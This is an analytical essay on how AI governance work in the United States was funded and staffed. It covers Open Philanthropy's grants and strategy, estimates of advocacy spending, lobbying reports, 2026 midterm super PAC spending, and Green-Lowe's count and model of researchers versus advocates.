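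- The research that might settle such questions was hard to delegate. He found it difficult to define a project that would help if the researcher was not thinking about the long run.

The shortage of people therefore held up the research, and the lack of answers held up the spending.

Muehlhauser advised longtermists to prepare for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of between one and 20 years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. If it came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to national security and technology officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few chip firms. Before then, longtermists could build credibility and learn how these institutions work, then use that credibility and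 knowledge once somebody knew what to ask for.

Muehlhauser's advice is the best evidence of a staged plan to get people into position first, choose goals later and use influence when it matters most. The advice was for individuals. He called it tentative and hoped some readers would do something quite different. He mentioned advocacy for the few goals that already seemed clearly good, but did not say which organisations should do it.

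In a comment under the post, a reader with the username weeatquince objected that research on intermediate goals was neglected rather than hard. Weeatquince had recently asked people at GovAI, CSET, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere about gaps in the field. Those people repeatedly said that nobody was doing policy research, or that it was another organisation's job. By policy research, weeatquince meant choosing goals and working out the policies to reach them. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2021), agreed that there was not much such research at any given time. He added that there had been "a fair amount of non-public work", which usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions.

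This is one person's memory of some conversations, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders assigned each group its role. If a funder had given the job to somebody, people at CSET and GovAI would presumably have known who.

### The fellowship and the map of the field

Muehlhauser's post also pointed readers to a new fellowship, which became Horizon. Open Philanthropy set the application deadline for September 2021 and offered placements in the executive branch, in Congress and at think tanks such as CSET. It described the work in each placement, saying, for instance, that fellows in Congress might draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. It also had evidence that offices wanted fellows. TechCongress fellows had received an average of seven offers each in 2020, and the year before, 100 congressional offices had competed for 30 fellows from the American Association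 for the Advancement of Science.

Staff placement looks like the most deliberate of the Washington roles. Open Philanthropy described the posts before it had anyone to put in them, organised the training, and planned to pay some of the fellows directly. The programme also addressed a shortage Muehlhauser had written about. Its stated purpose was only to help people gain policy experience and "test their fit" for policy work. Open Philanthropy did not name any policy it wanted the fellows to promote, which makes sense if it was still unsure which policies were good.

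In January 2022 Sam Clarke published *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, which divides AI governance work into roles. Strategy researchers choose the broad goals, and tactics researchers look for plans to reach them. Policy developers turn a plan into a precise request, advocates decide whom to ask and when, and officials carry out the policy. Field-builders recruit people for all of these roles.

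Clarke was describing the field, though, and called the overview his own synthesis. He drew partly on Muehlhauser's posts, so its resemblance to them is not independent evidence of what Open Philanthropy intended. He guessed that only about 60 people in AI governance had longtermist motives. He put CSET under tactics research, policy development and advocacy, with some strategy research, and he stressed that ideas also travel back from advocates to researchers. At the start of 2022 the chain was still mostly a hope, and one reader doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone the whole way from strategy to implementation.

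Clarke also argued that advocacy should start early because even people unsure of a policy would gain skill, contacts and credibility by working on it. He did not want the field to reach crunch time and "only then start learning". Muehlhauser had made much the same argument for careers in government. It applies equally to lobbyists, who also need years to get to know congressional staff.

### Firmer goals and a more active funder

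Open Philanthropy's goals became firmer. In 2023 Muehlhauser proposed a dozen goals for US policy, as tentative personal opinions. In the autumn of 2025 Open Philanthropy's job advertisement for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor* named four high-level goals: more transparency about what the most advanced AI systems can do, security standards for those systems, tests of them for national security risks, and institutions better able to anticipate such risks.

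The advisers would join what Open Philanthropy called its "engagement and advocacy work". They would build coalitions, develop relationships with both parties and steer grants, and the advertisement said the job was not a research position. Open Philanthropy did not expect them to have to register as lobbyists. The job is closer than anything in the 2020 post to what Carnegie's president did for Nunn and Lugar. It also fits the logic of sign uncertainty, since a funder with clearer goals was putting more effort into achieving them. But Open Philanthropy advertised the job more than six years after the CSET grant and about two years after several advocacy groups had started, some with other donors' money.

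Earlier that year, looking back on the first decade, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy had supported academic research, set up institutions and trained people because nobody knew which interventions would work. Their account was written in hindsight, which is a reason for suspicion, but it matches what Muehlhauser wrote at the time. They added that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, and regarded this as a strength. Two groups it funded, one of them RAND, had produced papers that suggested opposite answers on whether AI models make biological attacks more likely. Paying for both answers might well make sense to a funder still working out what to campaign for, but not to one assigning roles in a campaign.

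Berger and Oehlsen sorted their current work into visibility (seeing what AI systems can do), safeguards (guarding against the worst outcomes) and capacity (supplying the people and institutions for both). They gave advocacy no heading of its own, though they counted proposals such as California's SB 53, a law on AI safety, among the work they found valuable. Advocacy is also missing from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 programme page that invites governance proposals in six areas, including policy development, law and international governance. That omission is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy would fund in private, because a funder whose main donor is a private foundation has good legal reason not to publicly invite proposals from lobbyists.

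*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from late 2025, is the clearest statement that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, sometimes designed a role before it had an applicant. In it, the head of the AI governance team describes "active grantmaking", in which staff define an organisation they think should exist, search for a founder and persuade that person to take the money, reshaping the project around the founder's strengths and views. The team had done this several times, with what its head considered great success.

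According to the same post, active grantmaking took much more staff time than assessing applications and renewals, and perhaps most of the useful activities still had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders had received few promising applications. Examples included advocacy in neglected countries and technology for verifying international AI treaties.

In Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that when an organisation should exist and doesn't, helping to create it is "part of our jobs". Coefficient Giving had also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. But according to the same update, a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. This makes it harder to check every grant against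 an overall design.

Coefficient Giving also used the update to launch *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders for safety problems "that no one owns". It argued that AI needs its own institutions, as aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors. It offered a bounty for referrals and set up a network of talent scouts. But founders have considerable say in what they build. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* invites ideas beyond its own list, and advises applicants to talk first to anyone already working on the problem, since joining an existing group may be better. It describes Tailwind as Coefficient Giving's first call for founders. It would be odd for the first public search to come in 2026 if someone had drawn up a full set of roles years earlier.

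### A staged plan or a list of options

These texts are consistent with a staged plan. On this reading, Open Philanthropy paid for advice in 2019 because policymakers lacked it, trained people from 2021 because trained people were scarce, and hired its own policy advisers in 2025 once it had goals to advance. Uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm explains the order. But this reading requires Open Philanthropy to have foreseen the later steps. In 2021 Muehlhauser foresaw a time when trained people would use their influence, but he did not mention in print any lobbying groups that would work beside them.

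Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may have had a list of useful projects and funded whichever ones found a capable leader. This would fit Matheny's importance, the uneven run of grants and the repeated complaints about a shortage of applicants, but not the fellowship so well, because Open Philanthropy designed those posts itself.

The degree of planning probably differed by role. Open Philanthropy planned the supply of people. It had a research centre in mind but waited for the right founder. Its early texts describe advocacy as something to do for the few goals that seemed safe, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy assigned it to anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the chief known backer of two of the advocacy groups, made its own decisions.

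Private documents could change this picture, because Open Philanthropy wrote its posts for applicants, officials and possible critics as well as for the record. CSET's staff reviewed the write-up of their own grant before it went online. Muehlhauser warned in 2021 that readers without the right background would easily misunderstand him. If there was a plan, it would be in the work on goals that he described as non-public. A funder that hopes to influence legislation also has little reason to publish its targets.

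A more serious omission is that Open Philanthropy's public posts name only the groups it chose to support. Open Philanthropy blamed the gaps on a lack of promising proposals, while later critics blamed its reluctance to fund advocacy. A list of the lobbying groups it rejected would help settle the disagreement.

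## What grant records, tax returns and lobbying reports show

Funders publish the grants they make but not the ones they refuse. Still, the amounts and dates of grants are harder to revise later than a statement of strategy. If Open Philanthropy had a staged plan, its grants should have gone first to research, then to staff placement and then to advocacy.

Funders choose what to put in their online grant databases, and Longview appears to list few of its grants. On its tax return, a private foundation such as Good Ventures must name every organisation it pays, and a 501(c)(4) must name every American organisation to which it gives more than $5,000, though it can keep its donors' names private. Returns usually become public a year or more after the money is paid. Lobbying reports come out every quarter and are the most up to date, but they don't list the donors of the client who paid for the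 lobbying, only the client.

### Grants by kind of work

The table lists the main grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to the Washington groups, along with one to Global Shield, which campaigns for governments to prepare for global catastrophes.

| Recipient | Kind of work | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Analysis | $55 million (January 2019); about $42 million (2021) |
| RAND | Analysis and people | $5.5 million and $10 million (spring 2023); at least one more in 2025 |
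| CNAS | Analysis | More than $1 million (2025) |
| Technology policy fellowship | People | $2,869,940 (January 2022) |
| Horizon | People | $11.8 million (2023) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Persuasion | $3 million (August 2024) |
| Global Shield | Persuasion | More than $1 million (2025) |
| Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | Persuasion | None listed |

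CSET and RAND received about $112.5 million in grants whose amounts are known. The two fellowship grants came to about $14.7 million, and Americans for Responsible Innovation received $3 million. Percentages based on these totals would be misleading because CSET's first grant covered five years, the 2022 fellowship grant covered a single group of fellows, and part of RAND's money went on training. Research centres also cost more to run than lobbying groups, since a handful of lobbyists can cover the relevant committees. But CSET's first grant was 18 times as large as the one to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and running costs probably do not explain all of that difference.

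The fellowship grant also shows how the accounts combine different kinds of work. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, the money supported 15 fellows, at an average of about $191,000 each. It went to the fellows, some of their host organisations and the cost of running the programme. Several hosts were think tanks, so a grant for placing people may also have paid for some analysis. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, and the published total does not separate the two.

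The order of Open Philanthropy's large grants is consistent with either following a staged plan or funding promising groups as they appeared. It paid for a research centre in January 2019, for fellows three years later, and for a lobbying group two years and seven months after that. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not exist until 2023, so Open Philanthropy could not have funded it earlier. A funder with a firm plan for advocacy could have set up a lobbying group itself, as Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship, but no public grant suggests that it did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was backing the Center for AI Policy before Open Philanthropy made its first listed grant to a 501(c)(4).

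Open Philanthropy also kept funding older kinds of work after it took up new ones. It gave RAND its first large AI grants a year after the fellowship began, and in 2025 it was still making grants of more than $1 million each to CNAS, GovAI and an AI governance programme at Oxford. It seems to have funded several kinds of work at once, adding advocacy late and in small amounts.

### The estimate that under 2% goes to advocacy

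In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, which had closed by then, estimated that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Direct advocacy here means the sort of work a 501(c)(4) does, such as meeting policymakers and arranging events for them. A think tank report that argued for a law counted only if someone also took it to lawmakers.

The former employee, who called the method rough, looked through the main funders' published grants and estimated advocacy's share without fully adding them up. To allow for unpublished donations, the former employee widened the estimate to a 90% range of 1% to 15%. Someone else who knew the funding well guessed between 1% and 10%, most likely 2.5%. Total spending on AI safety was also a guess, at $400 million to $2 billion a year and most likely about $800 million. Taking 2.5% of $800 million gives $20 million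 a year for advocacy.

The estimate ranges from $4 million (1% of the lowest total) to $300 million (15% of the highest). A range that wide supports the claim that advocacy received a small share of the money, but it cannot show whether the share was 2% or 6%.

The estimate also uses all AI safety spending as its base, including grants for technical research, which would not have gone to lobbying anyway. Dividing by policy spending alone would show how donors split their policy money, and advocacy's share could be several times higher. Nobody has published a good figure for policy spending, so the following fractions are only illustrative. If policy work took a fifth of the $800 million, or $160 million, the same $20 million for advocacy would be 12.5% of it. If policy work took half, advocacy's share would be 5%.

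Unlisted grants are another source of bias, and they probably make advocacy's share of funding look too small. Some funders say they might leave political advocacy grants off a public list, so advocacy is probably more common among unlisted grants than listed ones, although some unlisted grants surely pay for research. For example, if donors list $400 million of grants and 2% goes to advocacy, that is $8 million. If they leave another $100 million unlisted and a quarter of it goes to advocacy, the true total is $33 million out of $500 million, or 6.6%. If none of the unlisted money goes to advocacy, the true share falls to 1.6%.

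The public data are not good enough to redo the sum with Open Philanthropy's policy grants alone. Its database lists 158 grants for 2025 under its AI programme, which may not be all of them. A search for the word "policy" finds three, to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, a European group that received money for a policy fellowship. The search misses at least five more grants of over $1 million each, including the ones to CNAS and GovAI. It also misses a grant to Global Shield that was expressly for advocacy. Global Shield appears to be a charity, so a count limited to 501(c)(4) groups would miss that grant too. A reliable total would require reading every grant and deciding how much of it paid for each kind of work, which even the funder may not know for a general support grant.

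Tax returns put an upper limit on how much AI advocacy money could have come from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Open Philanthropy's sister organisation. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so it can pay for lobbying where Good Ventures cannot. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a summary of its tax returns, puts its 2024 giving at 29 grants worth $16.8 million. If all of that had gone to AI advocacy, it would have been about 2% of the $800 million spent on AI safety that year. The real share was probably much smaller, because the grants cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes. Counting the Action Fund could therefore at most double the estimate of advocacy spending, and advocacy would still be a minor part of AI safety spending in 2024.

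### Lobbying by companies and by advocacy groups

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm reports every quarter what each client paid it, and an organisation with its own lobbyists reports what it spent. The reports also list the issues and bills the lobbyists worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Unlike the tax code, the Act counts attempts to persuade senior officials about regulations as lobbying. Nonprofits may instead report the figure they calculate for tax purposes, so two groups that do the same work can disclose different amounts.

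OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

A broader count by Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for political reform, found that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, on all issues and not only AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025. That total covers clients of every sort, which could include a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for AI diagnosis. POGO's figures for three companies are the most useful comparison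 with groups that lobby about AI safety, though Nvidia also lobbies on trade and many other issues.

The figures for advocacy groups are less complete. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, lists $2.81 million in lobbying spending by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a total that may cover more than one year. The group was also hiring an outside firm and two first-time federal lobbyists. A 2026 appeal to donors put lobbying spending by the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) at $310,000 for 2025. The appeal may exclude Americans for Responsible Innovation from that category because the group also works on present-day harms. Otherwise the two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if Americans for Responsible Innovation had spent the $2.81 million in the first nine months of 2026, the three companies would have outspent it by more than six to one.

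Companies outspend advocacy groups, but some of the company money pays for lobbyists who want part of what the advocates want. Anthropic, whose spending is part of the corporate total, has asked Congress for some regulation of companies like itself, and POGO notes that the companies' positions vary. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

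Disclosure reports are better evidence of what the groups lobby for than of how much influence they have. In a report signed in January 2026, The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) listed the annual defence bill, two bills on sales of advanced chips (the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act), the GUARD Act on children and chatbots, and a bill on jobs lost to AI. Only some of these have much to do with catastrophic risk. A longtermist donor to such a group would also be funding its work on other issues, although that work may help the group get meetings.

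### The Action Fund's own lobbyists

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund also hires lobbyists directly. Legis1 found two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to Kyle House Group. Neither report lists an issue, but Legis1 linked them to AI on the grounds that the Action Fund supports AI fellowships and that Open Philanthropy, under its new name, had described AI safety as a goal.

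Foreign aid is a much more likely subject. Kyle House Group (2025) disclosed the same fee, $110,000, for work on American foreign assistance in the first quarter of 2025, and said it had contacted Congress and the State Department. The earlier reports in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* also cover lobbying of the Senate and the US Agency for International Development on foreign aid bills. Most of Kyle House Group's other clients work on global health and development.

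The two 2026 reports may also describe a single payment. Legis1 put the firm's income from the Action Fund between April 2025 and April 2026 at $440,000, which is exactly four quarters at $110,000. When a firm files a corrected report, the original stays on the public register, so adding the two together would count the fee twice. Neither report lists an issue, so none of this is certain, but these filings contain no good evidence that the Action Fund lobbied Congress on AI.

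### Election money in 2026

Charities such as Good Ventures must stay out of elections, so the AI safety money that reached candidates on a large scale in 2026 came mostly from other donors. There was at least one earlier attempt, in 2022, when a committee financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent heavily to support Carrick Flynn, a former CSET researcher, in a Democratic primary in Oregon, which he lost.

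Most of the 2026 money passed through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates if they do not coordinate with a campaign. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported a count of $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, found from Federal Election Commission filings that committees favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million by 6 November. Gage's figure covers only super PACs' independent spending on races, while Curi's also includes donations by individuals, so the difference does not mean that either is wrong.

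The committees disagreed about tactics, and their money came from different places:

| Network | Main backers | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; Anthropic researchers | Support candidates of both parties who favour rules for AI companies |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees; teachers' and professors' unions | Oppose candidates who take AI industry money, mostly Republicans |
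| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Oppose Republicans over AI and data centres |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Support candidates of both parties who favour light regulation |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, the largest pro-regulation gift in either count. A gift to a nonprofit is not the same as spending on a race, and adding the $40 million to Curi's $48 million would count some of the money twice. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Some individuals also gave. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want candidates to be afraid to talk about AI.

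Gage's list of each committee's backers does not include Coefficient Giving. Curi describes it as a longstanding funder of AI safety groups with close ties to Anthropic executives, but attributes none of the $48 million to it. Holden Karnofsky, for example, who made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016, is married to Anthropic's president. Despite these personal ties, the available records give no reason to count Anthropic's political money as Coefficient Giving's. However, a 501(c)(4) can pass money to a super PAC without naming its own donors, so the records cannot rule out a contribution from Coefficient Giving.

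A closer link is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who has led both Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received the $3 million grant, and Public First. He could therefore use foundation money for research at one organisation and Anthropic's money for elections at the other. In practice, that would divide the work between them, whether or not any donor planned it.

These sums make the 2025 estimate of advocacy's share out of date, and by late 2026 it no longer supports the claim that almost no money goes to politics. The committees that favoured regulation spent more than twice the $20 million that the estimate assigned to direct advocacy in a year. Some of the money came from unions and Democratic donors, and it paid for advertising about candidates rather than meetings about bills.

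### Leading the Future and the results

Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors who wanted less regulation of AI. It favoured a single federal law that would override state laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving at all.

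The committee's largest single effort was the $8.2 million it spent opposing Alex Bores, the author of a New York AI safety bill, in a Democratic primary for the House. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes voters' anger at data centres as one of the causes. Leading the Future lost all three general election races that Gage classes as competitive. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where its candidate, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

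Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the best record on paper. All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost. Gage scores this as 11 out of 11, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance had already angered some Democrats who feared that attacking the party's candidates would help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

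Public First's results are a better test of whether support for AI regulation decided these races, because it backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. If support for regulation had been decisive, the gap between the parties should have been smaller. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

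Exit polling suggests that AI played a larger but not decisive part. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters chose corruption and the cost of living, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. They write for the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation lobbies for regulation, so a stronger claim would have served their interests. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having any view on catastrophic risk.

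Leading the Future, on the opposing side, finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors before the elections. That total does not measure the opposition's money alone, because it includes Anthropic's gifts to the other side.

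## What counts of staff show

One general grant can pay for both research and advocacy, so grant records often cannot separate the two. Job titles give a better idea of what people do all day. In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, then head of the Center for AI Policy, used them to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. His series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), put the total at 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.)

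### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe, who had worked in the field for three years, listed the organisations he knew and went through their websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles like "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles like "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He classed managers by what their staff did, splitting them half and half where necessary, and divided support staff in proportion to each organisation's research and advocacy. He made what he called a snap judgement about whether each person worked on AI governance at all.

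He left out several groups:

- Government employees, because they are not supposed to promote particular policies.
- Placement programmes, along with other organisations that mainly recruit people, raise money or run conferences.
- Technical safety researchers, and professors with no tie to a policy institute or advocacy group.
- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and had 22 staff. He was not sure that its main job was governance research.
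- British groups, including GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had 64 research posts between them.
- His own team of ten, because he expected them to need other jobs soon.
- People who want AI companies left to make their own decisions.

Some of these choices raised the ratio and others lowered it. The table shows the ratio when the staff he left out are included, with his own team counted entirely as advocates.

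| Who is included | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Plus the Center for AI Policy | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Plus Epoch AI | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Plus the three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Plus all of them | 288.5 | 65.75 | 4.4 |

The British row is probably too broad, since Apollo Research mostly tests AI models. But every version of the count has at least three researchers for each advocate.

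Green-Lowe said he was confident that the true ratio of researchers to advocates, by his method, was between 3 and 4. That range is narrow for a count that took a few hours. If he had mistaken nine advocates for researchers, the true ratio would be 3, and if he had mistaken five researchers for advocates, it would be above 4. He would have had to misclassify about 73 people for the two groups to be equal in size, which is hard to believe.

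He did not publish the list because, he explained, some of the organisations on it present themselves as ordinary think tanks and others feared attacks from politicians such as Senator Cruz. He thought their discretion was a mistake but did not want an argument about it to distract from his main point. He offered to show the list to people he trusted with a good reason to see it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how he classed, say, a think tank fellow who spends two days a week in congressional offices.

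Green-Lowe also had a stake in the result. The first post in *An Activist View of AI Governance* was partly an appeal for funds for his own organisation, which was running out of money. In a later post he urged donors to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group. His stake is a good reason to want a second count by somebody else, but a weaker reason to think he exaggerated the imbalance, because leaving out Epoch and the British groups made it look smaller.

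### The argument for moving people into advocacy

Green-Lowe's case rests on a distinction between central and supporting work. Suppose a builder has a year to put up as many houses as possible on 300 acres. With a crew of 1,000, one of them should survey full-time, because better use of the land helps the other 999. With a crew of two, a full-time surveyor would be a waste, because equally accurate surveying would help only one carpenter. In AI policy, he argued, advocates are the carpenters and researchers are the surveyors.

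He then sorted policy work by how many steps separated it from his goal of changing AI companies' incentives.

| Level | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Congress passes the Take It Down Act, which covers one particular harm from AI |
| 1 | Advocacy | An open letter urges California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |
| 2 | Drafting | A policy specialist writes a model bill for advocates to show to politicians |
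| 3 | Commentary | An analyst argues over how much computing power should bring a model under a rule |
| 4 | Theory | RAND publishes a 73-page paper on whether AI could cause human extinction |

Work at each level has an effect only if people at the level below use it. Someone must turn a theory into a proposal, someone must draft the proposal as a bill, and someone must take the bill to a politician who will act on it. Green-Lowe thought most governance research sat at level 4 and that there was very little advocacy to make use of it. He wanted most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10% or 20% at level 2. He admired much of the theoretical work as scholarship, but doubted that one more paper would change any company's behaviour while so few people were available to take it to Congress.

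His experience in congressional offices supports this. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a member's district office asked him for materials explaining what a data centre is. Neither the staff nor the director needed new research.

The ladder is less convincing as a description of how ideas reach lawmakers. Ash Carter's report on Soviet nuclear weapons went almost straight from researchers to senators, and a congressional aide can read a paper without an advocate's help. Green-Lowe also judged the field by a handful of papers and did not sort his 202.5 researchers by level, so his count cannot show how many were writing theory and how many were already drafting bills.

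The building analogy's distinction between central and supporting work also doesn't settle whether AI policy has had enough research, which is a question of fact. In a large lawsuit, one barrister may speak in court for a team of several lawyers who prepared the case, but that doesn't mean the firm should have more barristers than other lawyers. The right number of surveyors is small because a plot of land needs only so much surveying.

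Green-Lowe came close to saying this in a reply to a reader. He wrote that the first study of which curable diseases get too little attention could be enormously valuable if a million doctors and nurses were ready to use it, but that the 200th study of the risks of AI was worth much less when only 60 advocates could use it.

### A simple model of the ratio

A small model shows how important research would have to be for the ratio of 3.6 to 1 to make sense. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that

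output = Aᵃ × Rʳ, where a + r = 1.

Output means useful changes in policy, and the exponents a and r represent how much each kind of work matters. If both are 0.5, doubling the number of advocates while keeping the number of researchers the same raises output by 41%. Economists often use the same formula for labour and machinery. It captures Green-Lowe's main idea, that research is worth more when there are more advocates to use it. It also implies that advocates are worth more when they have better research to use.

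When one person moves from research to advocacy, the extra advocate raises output by a proportion of roughly a/A, and the loss of a researcher lowers it by roughly r/R. The move is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. At the best split the two are equal, so the ratio of researchers to advocates, R/A, equals the ratio of the exponents, r/a.

A split of 3.63 researchers per advocate is best only if r is 3.63/4.63, or about 0.78. To defend the 2025 staffing, someone would have to believe that research matters more than three times as much as advocacy. The next table gives the best ratio for other values of r, and the gain from reassigning the same 258 people to match it.

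| Exponent on research (r) | Best ratio, researchers to advocates | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 21.5% |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 3.7% |
| 0.78 | 3.6 to 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 4.8% |

If research and advocacy matter equally, an even split would raise output by a little over 21%. That would require 73 people to change jobs, though moving the first 30 would bring about two-thirds of the gain. If research matters twice as much as advocacy, moving 30 people would add less than 4%, and retraining them could easily cancel that out. So the imbalance is a serious mistake only if research matters about as much as advocacy, or less.

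Green-Lowe's view was near the top of the table. At one point he supposed that a good advocate might be worth ten times a good researcher on current margins. With equal exponents, one more advocate is worth only 3.6 more researchers. A ratio of ten requires r to fall to about 0.27, which makes the best staffing roughly 2.8 advocates per researcher.

### Researchers who brief officials

Many researchers also talk to officials, so counting staff by job title may miss a good deal of advocacy. To adjust for this, Green-Lowe assumed that all 200 or so researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as full-time advocates. This removes 20 researchers and adds ten advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates is then about 180 to 65, still almost 3 to 1.

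He discounted their hours for several reasons. A full-time advocate can try a pitch on dozens of offices and improve it, and can justify paying for databases of congressional staff or an office near the Capitol. Research also tends to attract people who like to work alone. He suspected that some researchers counted activities that reached nobody in particular, such as posting recommendations on their organisation's website. He suggested they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and what those officials had agreed to do.

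The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. At his rate of effectiveness, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy before the two kinds of work were equal. A few people at research centres, particularly former officials, may do that, but the average analyst is unlikely to.

### Research that lasts

A paper written in 2021 is still available in 2026, while a meeting with an aide who has since left Congress may no longer be useful. Because research accumulates, it seems to make sense to employ more researchers, but it also means that the field already has several years of research and would lose little at first if it produced less. Advocates also build up skill and contacts, though these fade faster.

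Green-Lowe accepted that research had been the right priority a decade earlier, when the field barely existed. He argued that this was no longer true by 2025, because researchers had already proposed a long list of policies that nobody had developed or taken to Congress. He called these orphaned policies and thought that adding more would not help much.

He also thought time was short. He estimated that a bill with strong support from both parties might pass in six to nine months, and that the agency responsible would then need more than a year to hire staff, write regulations and let companies adapt, so a popular bill introduced in May 2025 could have an effect by about October 2027. Support on that scale did not exist, and if building it took three years, the rules would take effect around 2030. That will alarm someone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2028,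 but someone who expects it in 2050 has time for more research first.

A reader who liked the posts still thought that both practical and abstract research were very important, because good enough answers did not yet exist. The main disagreement was about what advocates should ask for. Green-Lowe thought the existing ideas were good enough to start with and that almost any of them would be better than nothing. He also thought a bill's passage depends more on the news and the strength of its coalition than on its quality. He may be right, but that is also a reason to worry that a bad bill could pass.

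### Advocacy that does harm

The model leaves out harm, since it assumes that more advocates always produce more output. Muehlhauser's worry about "sign uncertainty" was that a successful campaign might make things worse. Green-Lowe replied that such doubt suits the early years of a field but was out of date by 2025. He put the cost of his organisation's proposals at about $1 billion a year for the AI industry and $60 million for the government, and compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. At $1 million per life, that chance is worth $1 trillion (0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million).

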